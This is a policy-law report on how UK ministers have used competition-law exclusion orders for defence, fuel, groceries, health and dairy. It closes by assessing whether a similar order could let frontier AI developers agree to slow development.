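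On 26 September 2021, after a surge in demand had caused problems at petrol stations, the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, activated what the government called the Downstream Oil Protocol. This is the only known activation. The UK Government's *Statement following meeting between the Business Secretary and fuel industry* describes the protocol's purpose as "sharing information and optimising supply". The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in its briefing *Panic at the pumps* (2021) that this would help companies send fuel to the areas that needed it most. The firm explains that the minister acted under the 2012 order, so no new legislation was needed. The order had by then been in force for nine and a half years.

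It is not clear how long the protocol stayed active. The day after its activation, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee wrote to the minister (*Downstream Oil Protocol*, 2021) to ask how long he expected the measure to last and how quickly it would help.

Fuel supply came under pressure again in 2026 after the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, was closed. The UK Government's *Jet fuel and travel plans* describes officials monitoring jet fuel stocks and working with airlines, airports and fuel suppliers. There is no known report that ministers activated the protocol this time, but they may have done so without much publicity.

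### Groceries, football and carbon dioxide

The minister made *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* on 17 December 2020, two weeks before the end of the Brexit transition period. Unlike the groceries order of March 2020, its title doesn't include "Coronavirus", which suggests that ministers were preparing for disruption to food supplies at the border as well as, or instead of, disruption from the pandemic. But the government revoked it in July 2021 through an order that dealt with coronavirus exclusions, so the two risks may have overlapped.

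The two orders of November 2021 are less informative. The carbon dioxide order was temporary, which suggests a supply problem. The other order covered football broadcasting, which is neither a defence industry nor an essential supply, so ministers must have been satisfied that some other public policy reason was exceptional and compelling. Without knowing that reason, we can conclude only that ministers have not confined the power to security and shortages.

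### Whether a standing interest can be exceptional

Ministers have accepted both long-standing interests and predicted emergencies as exceptional. The defence orders are the clearest examples of a long-standing interest. The government made them to keep certain skills in the UK for as long as the armed forces needed them, not in response to a war or sudden shortage. The 2006 and 2007 orders had no end date. The ministry described the requirement for nuclear submarines as "enduring" and "long-term", yet the minister was satisfied that the reasons were exceptional.

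Ministers also did not rush the early orders. They laid the warship order before Parliament 25 days before it took effect, the fuel order 21 days before, and *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* 30 days before. This is hard to reconcile with the business department's later description of paragraph 7 as an "emergency reserve power".

Ministers made the fuel order before any emergency had happened, because they considered the possibility of a shortage reason enough. The companies could not coordinate deliveries under it until a minister decided that a disruption was happening or threatened. The permanent part of the order was therefore much less harmful to competition than a permanent permission to cooperate would have been.

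Simmons & Simmons took a narrower view, suggesting that suspending competition law might be appropriate only in the short term. For a long-term problem such as climate change, it suggested, it might be better to amend the law or issue clearer guidance. The firm also reported that a member of the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for competition cases, found it ironic that the law could be suspended to keep fossil fuels flowing but not updated to help companies use less of them.

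This is a reasonable view of good policy, because Parliament can examine a permanent change to the law more thoroughly than an exclusion order. But it is an incomplete account of how ministers have used the power. The firm based its discussion mainly on the fuel and coronavirus orders, and the defence orders show the opposite.

Those orders still have limited value as precedents. They record ministers' decisions, and a court would not have to agree that a standing interest is enough. They also concern national defence, where courts tend to give ministers more discretion. A minister relying on them to address a long-term risk from commercial technology would have to explain why that risk was comparable.

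### The government's role in the agreements

The government was closely involved in most of the agreements that these orders covered. Under the missile and submarine orders, the government chose which companies could belong to the protected group. The orders covered other companies only for their agreements with members of that group. Under *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* (2008), for example, a company could join only if it had an agreement with the Secretary of State that designated it as a participant. The fuel order makes the minister both a party to the protocol and the person who activates it. The warship order was the only one that gave the government no formal role.

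This involvement let the government see what companies were planning and decide who could take part. It also gave the government a lot of influence over the market. Some respondents to the submarine consultation worried about how the ministry would decide which companies counted as main suppliers, since the rest would be excluded from the collaboration. Smaller AI developers might have the same concern if an order let a minister choose the members of a safety group.

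In the defence cases the government was also the customer. The Ministry of Defence would pay more if the suppliers used their cooperation to raise prices, so it had a strong reason to watch them, and it could use its contracts to control costs. In the fuel case the buyers were motorists and businesses, who were not parties to the protocol. An agreement among AI labs would resemble the fuel case in this respect, because most of the labs' customers would have no part in negotiating it.

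Each defence or fuel order was meant to keep a working fleet, missile expertise or petrol available. None was made to let companies delay a better product. The submarine collaboration came closest to reducing activity, since the ministry expected it to remove duplicated work and lead to some redundancies, but its purpose was to ensure that the UK could keep building submarines.

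## The COVID-19 orders for groceries and health services

In early March 2020, British shoppers began stockpiling toilet rolls, pasta, rice and long-life milk, and supermarkets struggled to keep them on the shelves. Some remedies, such as a common limit on how many packs each customer could buy, required competitors to talk to one another. The law firm Bristows, in *COVID-19* (2020), reports that several supermarkets asked for clarity on whether they could cooperate.

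The government announced on 19 March 2020 that it would relax competition law for the food sector. The change would let supermarkets share vans, stock and staff, according to *Competition laws relaxed to allow supermarkets to feed the nation* (2020), published by Defra, the environment and food department. The law firm Cooley pointed out in *UK Government Relaxes Application of Competition Law to Ease Grocery Supplies* (2020) that competition law already allowed some cooperation that was necessary and benefited consumers. But those rules were hard to apply, and Cooley thought this uncertainty, combined with high penalties, was deterring retailers from cooperating.

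Ministers made the orders for groceries and for English health services on 27 March. By the end of April they had made three more, for health services in Wales, ferry crossings of the Solent and dairy produce. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *A summary of the government's response to date* (2020) counted only four such orders in the previous 20 years. The new orders followed the same template of conditions, seen most clearly in the groceries order.

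### The conditions in the groceries order

The order protected agreements between "groceries-chain suppliers", meaning retailers and the businesses that supply them, and agreements between logistics firms that deliver, store or maintain things for the grocery trade. A supplier could be based anywhere in the world. The order also covered companies trying to enter the business, so a wholesaler that normally sold to restaurants could join an agreement to supply supermarkets. "Groceries" included food, drink, toiletries, cleaning products, pet food and non-prescription medicines, but not petrol, clothing, tobacco or flowers.

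*The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* contains a closed list of qualifying activities, the forms of cooperation that it permitted. Retailers and suppliers could:

- coordinate limits on how much of a product each customer could buy
- share staff or facilities, and bring in workers from other industries
- coordinate the range of groceries on sale, for example by simplifying product specifications
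- share information on daily stock levels and shortages
- share information on the services that logistics firms were providing
- coordinate help for critical workers and for vulnerable or isolated customers
- coordinate opening hours and temporary store closures
- coordinate supplies to areas that were particularly vulnerable to shortages

Logistics firms had a shorter list of five permitted activities. They could share labour and facilities, and exchange information about available workers, storage capacity, warehouse services and delivery vehicles.

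The lists had no general category for similar or related conduct, so supermarkets that wanted to cooperate on something else needed another legal basis. But some of the listed activities, such as agreeing to open for fewer hours or sell fewer products, would ordinarily be serious restrictions of competition because they give customers less.

An activity qualified only insofar as it did not involve sharing "any information regarding costs or pricing". Two supermarkets could tell each other how much rice they had left, but not what they had paid for it or what they planned to charge. The business department, then called BEIS, wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020) that the order also did not cover collusion on future business planning. The order does not mention business planning, but the department could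 rely on the requirement that the agreement be meant to prevent or reduce a disruption to grocery supplies that had arisen for a reason relating to coronavirus.

Any restriction of competition in the agreement also had to relate to the listed activities and be limited to a consumer grocery market that the disruption had affected. This condition was potentially harsher than the ban on price information because it applied to the agreement as a whole. Supermarkets that added a clause dividing up sites for new stores could have lost their protection for the rest of the agreement too.

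This condition is badly worded for logistics firms. When two hauliers pool their lorries, they restrict competition mainly in haulage, but the order allowed restrictions only in a market for groceries. A court would probably have read the condition generously, because a literal reading would leave the hauliers with very little protection. Ministers later made another order because of defects in this one, and the wording of this condition may have been one of them.

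The order backdated its protection to 1 March, which mattered to the supermarkets because the largest chains had been exchanging information on stocks since 6 March, more than three weeks before the order came into force.

Companies had to notify the Secretary of State of each agreement within 14 days of making it. For agreements already in effect, the 14 days ran from 28 March, when the order came into force. They had to give the names of the parties, the nature of the agreement, its date and the groceries it concerned. They did not have to send the agreement itself or estimate its effect on customers. Notification was a condition of the exclusion, so the Chapter I prohibition still applied to any agreement that nobody notified.

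The minister had to keep a public register of notified agreements, but had no power under the order to approve or reject them. Being on the register therefore did not mean that an agreement met the other conditions, and the CMA could still have investigated one that did not.

The groceries order had no fixed end date. Once the minister considered that there was no longer a significant disruption or a threat of one, they had to publish a notice setting an end date for the disruption period at least 28 days ahead. BEIS explained that the 28 days were only for winding down arrangements in an orderly way.

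The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments objected to a similar notice in the dairy order. Its objection applied even more strongly to the groceries order, which would have continued indefinitely unless the minister acted, whereas the dairy order at least had a three-month limit. The government revoked the groceries order on 8 October 2020, a little over six months after it took effect. A later UK Government text of the English health order shows that ministers also removed the notice provision from that order. They may have accepted the committee's point, although the text includes no reason for the change.

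### How the health orders differed

The English health order, *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2020), had the same conditions on notification, backdating and the closing notice. Its purpose condition required the agreement to help the NHS deal with the effects of coronavirus on health services for patients in England. It differed in who could take part and how far they could cooperate.

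The groceries order covered agreements between private businesses. The health order also covered agreements between the NHS and private hospitals, which it calls independent providers. NHS England, the body that runs the health service nationally, could make an agreement with a single provider or with a trade association. Independent providers could also make agreements among themselves without any NHS body.

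The ban on sharing cost and price information applied only between private providers. They could disclose their costs to the NHS, which was about to pay those costs. In *(How) is COVID-19 reframing interaction between the NHS and private healthcare?*, the academic lawyer Guy (2023) suggests that the ban was probably aimed at the market for private patients, because a national tariff already fixed the prices of NHS treatments.

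Hospitals could also jointly buy goods and services, including equipment, vehicles and the services of staff. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on sharing cost information, because two private hospital groups that place a joint order for ventilators will normally each learn what the other is paying. The hospitals could have avoided the problem by letting an NHS body do the buying, but the order contains no guidance on how to buy jointly without one.

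The most far-reaching activity on the list was agreeing which provider would offer which services, and where. For example, private hospitals could agree that one of them would take all the urgent cancer surgery in a county while another stopped doing it. They could also agree to "limit or expand the scale or range" of their services. Such agreements would normally count as market sharing or limiting output, both of which the Act lists as examples of anti-competitive agreements. Ministers allowed them in order to free beds and staff for patients who needed them more urgently.

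The order for Wales gave health services the same kind of protection in largely identical wording. The Solent order let ferry operators work together to maintain the Isle of Wight's link with the mainland.

The government revoked the Solent order and both health orders on 29 July 2021. According to Guy, the contracts between the NHS and the private hospitals had expired on 31 March, so the health orders stayed in force for about four months after the main arrangements they protected had ended.

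The Omicron variant spread in late 2021. In January 2022 NHS England signed a new agreement with ten private healthcare companies to provide extra capacity if local hospitals needed it. The earlier order was no longer available, so the minister made a new one, *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2022), on 10 February. It came into force on 9 March and expired on 31 March.

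The new order listed the same five activities but expired on a fixed date rather than by ministerial notice. The minister backdated it to 7 December 2021, so it covered 92 days before it came into force and 23 days afterwards. If the providers needed an exclusion at all, they spent most of the winter relying on a minister to grant it later.

Guy questions whether this type of order suits a pandemic. A shortage of pasta has a fairly clear beginning and end, but new variants and successive lockdowns made it hard to see how a "healthcare disruption period" could have a definite end. The sequence of orders supports this point, because the first order outlasted the contracts and was then unavailable when Omicron arrived. But an open-ended order would have continued to permit cooperation after it was no longer needed. A series of short orders at least requires a minister to decide each time that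 the reasons are exceptional and compelling.

### What the companies notified

BEIS's *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)* is the public register. The department numbered the entries under each order, which gives a rough count. This table omits the dairy entries.

| Order | Entries | Who notified |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | At least 18 | Supermarkets, including Asda, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Iceland |
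| Health services, England, 2020 | 4 | The private hospitals' trade body |
| Health services, Wales, 2020 | 1 | The same trade body |
| Solent ferries | At least 3 | Includes the Isle of Wight Transport Infrastructure Board |
| Health services, England, 2022 | 1 | The private hospitals' trade body |

There are more entries for groceries than there are agreements, because each company could send its own notification of an agreement it shared with others. Asda's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020), dated 10 April, describes four agreements. Sainsbury's sent a notification of the same four on the same day, in almost the same words, which suggests the companies worked from a common draft. These two notifications, two later ones from Asda, and one each from Iceland and Tesco contain twelve descriptions covering six different agreements.

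The broadest was an exchange of information among eleven retailers: Asda, the Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco, Aldi, Lidl, Waitrose, Iceland, Ocado and M&S. From 6 March they shared stock positions, shortages and trade patterns for all the groceries they sold. Defra and the British Retail Consortium, a trade body, hosted the discussions, and the environment secretary or the Prime Minister joined some of the calls. A minister's presence on a call does not make an agreement lawful, so the companies needed the backdated protection even though the government had encouraged their conduct.

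A smaller group (Asda, the Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's and Tesco) coordinated limits on purchases. They discussed possible limits, mainly for popular items such as toilet rolls, long-life milk, rice, pasta and soap, and began to introduce them on 10 March, with different limits for different products. When Asda wrote a month later, some retailers were already lifting them. The five companies also coordinated changes to opening hours to give staff more time to restock and make shopping easier for groups such as NHS workers.

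Under the agreement on vulnerable customers, the government gave the supermarkets data on people whom the NHS or Defra had identified as clinically vulnerable and socially isolated. The supermarkets compared the data with their lists of home-shopping customers and loyalty-card members, and emailed those who appeared in both to offer priority delivery slots. They began doing this on 3 April. Asda notified similar arrangements for Wales and Scotland on 22 April.

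Tesco and Asda each notified a Northern Irish version on 26 May, with Sainsbury's and Iceland as the other parties. By then the companies were also discussing how to contact vulnerable people who were not on any of their lists. This kind of cooperation seems unlikely to do much harm to competition. The supermarkets may have notified it mainly because notification took little effort and the penalty for misjudging the law was high.

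The Independent Healthcare Providers Network (IHPN), the trade body for private healthcare companies, notified the agreements for hospitals. Guy describes the first, notified on 9 April 2020, in which 27 IHPN members made their hospitals, equipment and staff available to the NHS. They also agreed to follow NHS rules on which non-emergency operations to cancel and which to prioritise, so they could still treat only a limited range of private patients.

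On 30 April IHPN (2020) notified an agreement on using spare capacity for urgent private patients. The same number of providers agreed with NHS England on a system that sorted cases by urgency, under which "normal" cases would continue to wait. Insured patients might have to go to a different hospital than usual, depending on which had room. Each hospital would write to each insurer separately every week to report how much capacity it had.

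In October IHPN (2020) notified a revised contract with the NHS. COVID-19 cases had fallen, and the hospitals were turning to the backlog of routine treatment for both NHS and private patients. NHS England was still meeting all of the private hospitals' operating costs, so it negotiated new terms to get better value, including a guaranteed minimum deduction for what the hospitals earned from private patients. The new terms also allowed it to call the hospitals back to emergency working. Nine providers had left the arrangement, including HCA and the London Clinic. In December IHPN notified the last agreement under the 2020 order, which envisaged a return to normal business from 1 April 2021.

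The notifications also show weaknesses in the system. Asda and Sainsbury's both wrote that it was sometimes hard to identify the boundaries of a single agreement, because the retailers kept adjusting their arrangements as the crisis developed. They therefore planned to notify only activities that were clearly different from those they had already described. This was reasonable and saved paperwork, but it let the companies decide how much to disclose on the register.

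The 14-day deadline caused problems too. Most of the private hospitals signed the revised contract on 10 September 2020, but the trade body did not notify it until 22 October, six weeks later. That was too late under the order as ministers originally made it, so the hospitals may not have had the protection they thought they had. The supermarket Iceland notified on 20 May that it had joined the agreement on vulnerable customers, and gave a start date of 10 April. Its position is less clear, because other supermarkets had already notified the agreement and the order does not set out what a company that joins later must do.

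The public also saw the entries late. BEIS first published the register on 21 May 2020, almost eight weeks after the groceries order took effect and well after some supermarkets had lifted their purchase limits. It added the 2022 health order to the register on 22 April 2022, three weeks after that order expired. Anyone who thought an agreement was harmful would have had little chance to object in time to make a difference.

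### The CMA's guidance

The orders gave the CMA no role. Companies notified the minister, who decided when the disruption was over. On 25 March 2020, three days before the groceries order came into force, the CMA separately published guidance on cooperation during the pandemic to reassure businesses.

In the guidance the CMA explained when it would take no enforcement action against temporary cooperation. The measures had to:

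- be appropriate and necessary to avoid a shortage or secure supplies
- be clearly in the public interest
- contribute to the benefit or wellbeing of consumers
- deal with critical issues that arose from the pandemic
- last no longer than those issues required

The CMA also explained how it would apply the ordinary conditions for exemption to this kind of cooperation. It warned that it would not tolerate companies using the crisis as a cover for non-essential collusion, such as needlessly exchanging future prices. Separately, it set up a taskforce to monitor complaints about pricing and sales practices during the pandemic.

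The guidance applied to every industry, so a manufacturer of hand sanitiser could rely on it without lobbying for an order. But it gave weaker protection than an order, because it only described how the CMA would use its own discretion. A customer or competitor could still sue for damages. A company also had to judge for itself whether its cooperation was "necessary" and "clearly in the public interest", and a court might disagree.

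*Feeding the nation in times of crisis*, an article in the *Competition Law Journal*, draws a central contrast between guidance, which provides "a degree of comfort", and an exclusion order, which gives companies certainty in advance. It argues that the real value of the groceries order was to spare companies from assessing whether their agreements complied with competition law, rather than to permit agreements that did not. This fits the notified agreements fairly well. Giving vulnerable people priority delivery slots might have been lawful anyway. Coordinating purchase limits and opening hours was riskier, and few companies would have wanted to work out whether it was lawful in the middle of a crisis.

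That certainty was incomplete because EU competition law still applied in the UK until the end of 2020. Companies had to satisfy the EU rules as well if their agreement was likely to affect trade between EU countries, as one with a large foreign supplier might. BEIS wrote only that the cooperation would ordinarily breach "domestic" competition rules.

### What is known about the effects

The government did not prepare an impact assessment for the groceries order or either English health order. For groceries, BEIS said this was because the order was emergency legislation, which it expected to last less than 12 months. It also did not hold a formal consultation, because of the urgency.

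This was a fair reason in March 2020, when officials had to draft the order within days. It is less convincing for the 2022 health order, which took effect almost four weeks after the minister made it and mostly covered cooperation that had already happened. Urgency was also no obstacle to assessing any of the orders afterwards. The groceries order had no statutory review clause. BEIS promised to review regularly whether supplies were still disrupted, but those reviews would show when to end the order, not how it had affected competition.

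BEIS briefly discussed the risks. It acknowledged that relaxing competition law carried a longer-term risk that companies would learn how their competitors operate. It considered this risk much smaller than the harm from disrupted food supplies, and pointed to the ban on sharing costs and prices as a safeguard. It also wrote that supermarkets could benefit from meeting higher demand, but expected any extra revenue to come only from that demand. The department gave no figures to support these predictions.

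Critics can reasonably say that the safeguard addressed only part of the risk. Eleven retailers, including all the largest chains, were discussing shortages and trade patterns for every product they sold. Even without seeing prices, a company can learn from such discussions which of a rival's suppliers are unreliable, how the rival's stores cope with a surge in demand and how quickly they restock. The companies would still have this information after the government revoked the order.

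Most of this information went out of date quickly. A supermarket's stock of pasta on 12 March 2020 was of no commercial use by the summer, and customers could see purchase limits and opening hours for themselves. The lasting risk came from the contacts and habits of discussion that the companies formed, which are harder to measure. The register helps little, because the notifications record the subjects that companies discussed but not what they told each other. Changes in grocery prices would not reliably show the effect either, because the pandemic also altered demand, costs and shopping habits when the order took effect.

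Another objection is that orders like this favour large companies. The parties to the six known grocery agreements were all national chains with direct access to ministers. Small shops faced the same shortages but had no one to tell them where stock was available. However, the order did not name any companies or set a minimum size, and BEIS noted that small businesses could use it too. But permission to cooperate helps a company more if it already meets regularly with its rivals and the government.

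There is also disagreement about accountability. *Feeding the nation in times of crisis* argues that the order had the advantage of making a minister, rather than the competition authority, politically responsible for setting competition law aside and for the consequences to competitors, suppliers and different groups of consumers. This is right in principle, because choosing between open competition and reliable food supplies for vulnerable people is a political decision. In practice, the minister made the order while Parliament was in recess and the register appeared late, so although the public knew who was responsible, they had little information with which to hold the minister to account.

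The most specific evidence about results concerns the health orders, and it is mostly critical. Guy cites a 2022 review by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, which found that very few COVID-19 patients were treated in private hospitals. Many doctors work both for the NHS and privately, so the deal often gave the NHS extra buildings and equipment without extra staff to run them. Many private hospitals stood empty while private waiting lists grew. The association had an interest, since the deal temporarily restricted the work of doctors who practised only privately, but the shortage of staff is a plausible explanation for the empty beds.

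Some of the benefit went to the private hospitals. One surgeon, whom Guy quotes from *The Independent*, said that they would have gone bankrupt during the lockdown without the contract. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the fact that the NHS paid all their operating costs when they could treat few private patients.

The exclusion order was only partly responsible for this. It allowed the hospitals to negotiate together, but NHS England decided to reserve so much capacity and to pay for it in full. In March 2020 it did not know how many beds it would need, and insuring against a shortage partly explains the unused capacity. The order did affect the negotiations, however, because a buyer cannot easily play 27 competing providers against one another to get a lower price when they negotiate through one trade body. The NHS was a powerful enough customer to renegotiate the terms within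 months, which ordinary customers of cooperating companies could not have done.

The order also could not make private hospitals cooperate. During 2021 the *Health Service Journal* reported complaints that private providers were resisting NHS requests to take more patients and prioritising private patients. By then private work had recovered, so the hospitals had less reason to help. An exclusion order removes a legal obstacle to cooperation, but whether companies cooperate still depends on their contracts and commercial interests.

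## The COVID-19 order for dairy

On 30 April 2020 the government allowed dairy companies to agree with one another to produce less milk. A pacing agreement would also limit what competitors produce, so the dairy order is the most obvious precedent for one.

### The surplus

Dairy farmers cannot pause production, because cows need milking at least twice a day and raw milk soon spoils. When cafes and restaurants closed in March 2020, some dairies lost many of their customers almost at once. FarmingUK's *Farmers forced to dump thousands of litres of milk* reported that demand from food businesses fell by 70 per cent in early March, while demand from shops rose by only 15 to 20 per cent. Freshways, a London processor, normally made about 40 per cent of its sales to coffee shops, restaurants and hotels, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *UK farmers forced to dump milk*. Freshways cut the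 price it paid farmers to 24p a litre and, with staff off sick, could not collect all their milk.

Across the whole industry, the fall in demand was modest. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body that farmers help to fund, estimated it at 2 million litres a day. That was about 5 per cent of UK milk production, which was over 40 million litres a day according to Defra's *Additional support for dairy industry during coronavirus response* (2020).

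The surplus milk was harder to absorb because it came in spring, when cows typically give 12 per cent more milk than their annual average, according to BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus)* (2020). People in the UK drink half of the country's milk fresh, so the industry had limited capacity to turn the surplus into butter or milk powder.

Some farmers poured away a total of more than 1 million litres of milk between 6 and 20 April, according to a dairy farmers' association survey reported in Farmers Weekly's *Pressure mounts on Defra for dairy support package*. That was less than 0.2 per cent of what UK farms produced in the fortnight, though the survey may have missed some of the discarded milk.

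The AHDB estimated that farmers lost about £280,000 in April from discarded milk and £7 million from price cuts. (*The Dairy Sector*, a research brief on the pandemic's effects on food supply, attributes the £7 million to discarded milk, apparently by mistake.) The order's stated purpose was to prevent waste, but a joint production cut also tends to raise prices, which would have helped with the farmers' larger loss.

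### The production-cut clause

Much of *The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) resembles the groceries order. Under article 3(2), farmers, processors and milk traders could share information on surplus milk and spare processing capacity, pool staff and facilities, and coordinate how they stored the surplus. Article 3(3)(a) went further and allowed "coordination as regards the temporary reduction of milk production".

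An agreement of this kind is normally among the most serious breaches of competition law. If rival producers all cut output, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises, so the producers get the result of price-fixing without discussing a price. Morgan Lewis' *UK Competition Law Exemption for Dairy Industry Comes to an End* lists limiting output or supply among the cartel arrangements for which individuals can be imprisoned for up to five years, and says directors can be disqualified for up to 15 years.

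Production cuts had their own conditions in article 5(4):

- The purpose of the agreement had to be to avoid or reduce the disposal of surplus milk, or to limit the environmental damage from disposing of it. A disruption in demand relating to coronavirus had to be the cause of the surplus.
- The agreement could restrict competition only through the production cut or through sharing advice on disposal, and only in a UK dairy market that the disruption had affected.

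The companies also had to notify the agreement and keep costs and prices out of their discussions, as under the groceries order. Their coordination could not have the object of excluding a supplier from the market, but the agreement could still qualify if a cut unintentionally put a small farm out of business.

The order defined surplus milk as milk "excess to customer demand", so companies could not lawfully use the clause just to raise prices. In practice, it would have been hard to tell whether companies were cutting production to reduce waste or to raise prices, because a cut does both. The order did not limit the size of a cut or require a minister to approve it.

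The separate conditions also created a problem for companies planning a production cut. They would need to know how much surplus milk there was, but a different provision, article 3(2), covered sharing that information, and each set of conditions allowed only the restrictions of competition on its own list. On a literal reading, a single agreement that restricted competition under both lists would have met neither set of conditions, so careful companies would have needed two agreements.

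### Why the government allowed it

BEIS acknowledged that this cooperation would ordinarily break the law. Its main argument was that consumers would lose little, because prices were unlikely to fall without the order: farmers would dispose of the extra milk instead of selling it. BEIS also feared that farms would close if the waste continued, causing milk shortages and higher prices when cafes reopened. It expected production cuts to have only a small effect, since changing a cow's diet reduces its yield only slightly.

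The argument about consumers is convincing for milk that would otherwise have been thrown away, but weaker for the rest of the surplus. Processors turned some of the extra milk into storable products, and wholesale prices in April fell by 18 per cent for butter and 30 per cent for cream. A bakery that bought butter benefited from the lower price, and would have lost some of that benefit if farmers had jointly cut production by more than the amount going to waste.

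### What the industry notified

Nobody notified a joint production cut. BEIS's public register has two dairy entries, and Morgan Lewis confirms there were only two by the time the order expired. Both came from Dairy UK, the processors' trade association, and concerned surveys under article 3(2). Companies could have agreed cuts without notifying them, but the order would not have protected those agreements.

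Dairy UK (2020) described the first two surveys in a notification dated 22 May. It had asked processors how much milk they expected to discard and how much spare capacity they had. One staff member handled the replies, and other companies generally saw only anonymous totals. If a processor with spare capacity agreed, Dairy UK named it to companies that expected to discard milk but did not say how much capacity it had. On 29 May, Dairy UK (2020) gave notice of a third survey.

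| Survey | Companies replying | Annual milk volume covered | Expected disposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 32 | 11.35 billion litres | Small, from a tiny fraction of the companies |
| Early May | 22 | 9.12 billion litres | For mid-May, a third of the earlier forecast |
| Late May | 19 | 9.08 billion litres | None |

Dairy UK had been unwilling to start without legal clearance. On 21 April, nine days before the minister made the order, Defra emailed to confirm that the change would be retrospective and that the industry should consider it "effective now". The email could not suspend the Competition Act, so the companies were relying on ministers to make the order as promised.

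Dairy UK may still have missed the deadline for notifying the April survey. Earlier agreements had to be notified within 14 days of 2 May, when the order came into force, and Dairy UK's first notification was six days late. This probably mattered little, because such a cautious exchange of information might have been lawful without the order.

Milk buyers did reduce production, but they appear to have acted separately. About 40 per cent of the companies in the April survey had measures in place. Three had asked their farmers to cut back voluntarily. Others already used contracts that paid a lower, market-linked price for part of a farmer's milk, so farmers had less incentive to produce that part when the market price fell. By late April, buyers had asked 24 per cent of farmers in Great Britain to produce less. Buyers did not need article 3(3)(a) to make such decisions separately.

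### The outcome

The worst of the disruption was over before the order took effect. On 27 April Dairy UK and the AHDB told Defra that they expected no "systemic industry wide problem" of discarded milk that spring. They blamed the problems in early April mainly on a lull in shop sales after the panic buying, and sales had since picked up.

According to *The Dairy Sector*, the industry cut production by 75 million litres at the spring peak. That was about 0.5 per cent of the year's output of 15.3 billion litres, the most UK farms had produced since 1990. Some of the reduction was due to dry, sunny weather, which slowed the growth of grass. Prices had recovered to a six-year high by mid-July.

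No one notified a production cut, so there is no evidence that article 3(3)(a) contributed to any of this. There is better evidence that the rules on sharing information did. An industry expert interviewed for *The Dairy Sector* in July 2020 credited the relaxation of competition law with helping processors find spare capacity. But the government was also giving direct help. Defra's *New support for England's dairy farmers* (2020) announced payments of up to £10,000 each for eligible farmers and a £1 million advertising campaign.

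In its notification of 29 May, Dairy UK wrote that the order "can now be withdrawn". The government let it run until it expired on 1 August, so the order protected agreements for four months, including the backdated period from 1 April. A week after Dairy UK's notification, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments published its doubts about the notice for ending the disruption period early. Those doubts may have discouraged ministers from using the notice.

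The order of September 2020 removed the notice provision from the other four coronavirus orders. According to BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020), the government made this change in response to the committee's reports. From then on, ministers needed a new statutory instrument to end an order.

### Cutting milk production and slowing AI development

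The dairy order shows that a minister has found exceptional and compelling reasons to let competitors limit their output together. AI labs could cite it against a claim that paragraph 7 cannot cover such a serious restriction. The Joint Committee's only doubt about the order concerned the notice. The European Commission also let EU producers plan milk production together during the pandemic, so British ministers were not alone in thinking this defensible.

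The order is still a weak precedent. No court reviewed it, and because nobody notified a joint production cut, it provides no evidence of what happens to a market when competitors use such a permission.

The dairy order differs most from a pacing agreement in what customers lose. The government defended the production cut on the basis that the milk had no buyer, whereas customers want more capable AI models and pay for them. If the labs delayed the next generation by six months, a software company that would have used it would have to wait, and the labs would be under less pressure to cut the prices of their existing models. A minister therefore could not repeat BEIS's argument that customers would lose little, and would have to argue that public safety justified the loss.

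Paragraph 7 allows that argument, since it does not require customers to be unharmed. The health orders are a better precedent on this point, because they let hospitals postpone operations that private patients wanted. But those hospitals were freeing beds and staff for other patients, a benefit much easier to measure than the lower risk of harm a pacing agreement would bring.

Supporters of a slowdown could fairly point out that BEIS also considered harm to third parties, because discarded milk can pollute land and rivers. But preventing that pollution did not require anyone to go without milk they wanted.

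The milk surplus was also small and sure to shrink as the spring peak passed. Dairy UK could measure it in litres every few weeks, and by late May its members expected to discard nothing. There is no comparable measure of whether safety work has caught up with AI capabilities. There is also no natural limit on how much a pacing agreement could slow development, whereas a farmer can reduce a cow's yield only so far.

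The markets also differ. Great Britain had about 9,200 dairy farmers, so a cut agreed by a handful of them would hardly have affected the price. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and an agreement among them could set the pace for most of the market. But a UK order could reach almost the whole milk supply, since imports made up 0.8 per cent of the milk that UK dairies processed in 2020. AI models are easy to sell across borders, so a foreign developer outside the agreement could keep releasing better models to British customers. That would reduce both the harm to those customers and the safety benefit of the slowdown.

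According to BEIS, the dairy order, like the groceries order, did not cover collusion on "future business planning". Farmers could agree a temporary cut in milk production without discussing their long-term plans. An order for AI companies would have to permit this kind of discussion, because labs could not agree to slow down without discussing what they intend to train and when.

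## What an exclusion order for AI companies would have to say

No draft of an exclusion order for AI companies is known to exist. The illustrative order below adapts the COVID-19 orders to frontier AI labs with as few changes as possible, to show what the old wording would protect and where it would fail. The illustration does not address whether a minister could lawfully make such an order.

The best template is the second groceries order, *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*. By December 2020 ministers had dropped the clause that let them end the permitted period by notice, and this order would instead last until they revoked it or until a fixed date, originally 31 March 2021. The minister backdated it only to 17 December, the day of signature. An AI order with the same backdating rule would not protect anything the labs had agreed while still lobbying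 for it. Suppose the illustrative order comes into force on 1 March and expires on 31 August.

### Parties and purpose

The groceries orders defined the parties by their business, and included anyone "actively seeking" to enter it. An AI order could cover any person who develops, or is actively seeking to develop, a general-purpose AI model using more than a stated amount of computing power. A start-up that had raised money but not yet trained a large model could then join a testing scheme before its rivals settled the tests. As in the groceries orders, a company could be based anywhere in the world.

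Officials can check fairly easily whether a company meets a computing threshold, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a company with a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The minister could instead choose the members, as the government did for missiles and submarines. That would be more precise, but a newcomer would need the government's permission to take part.

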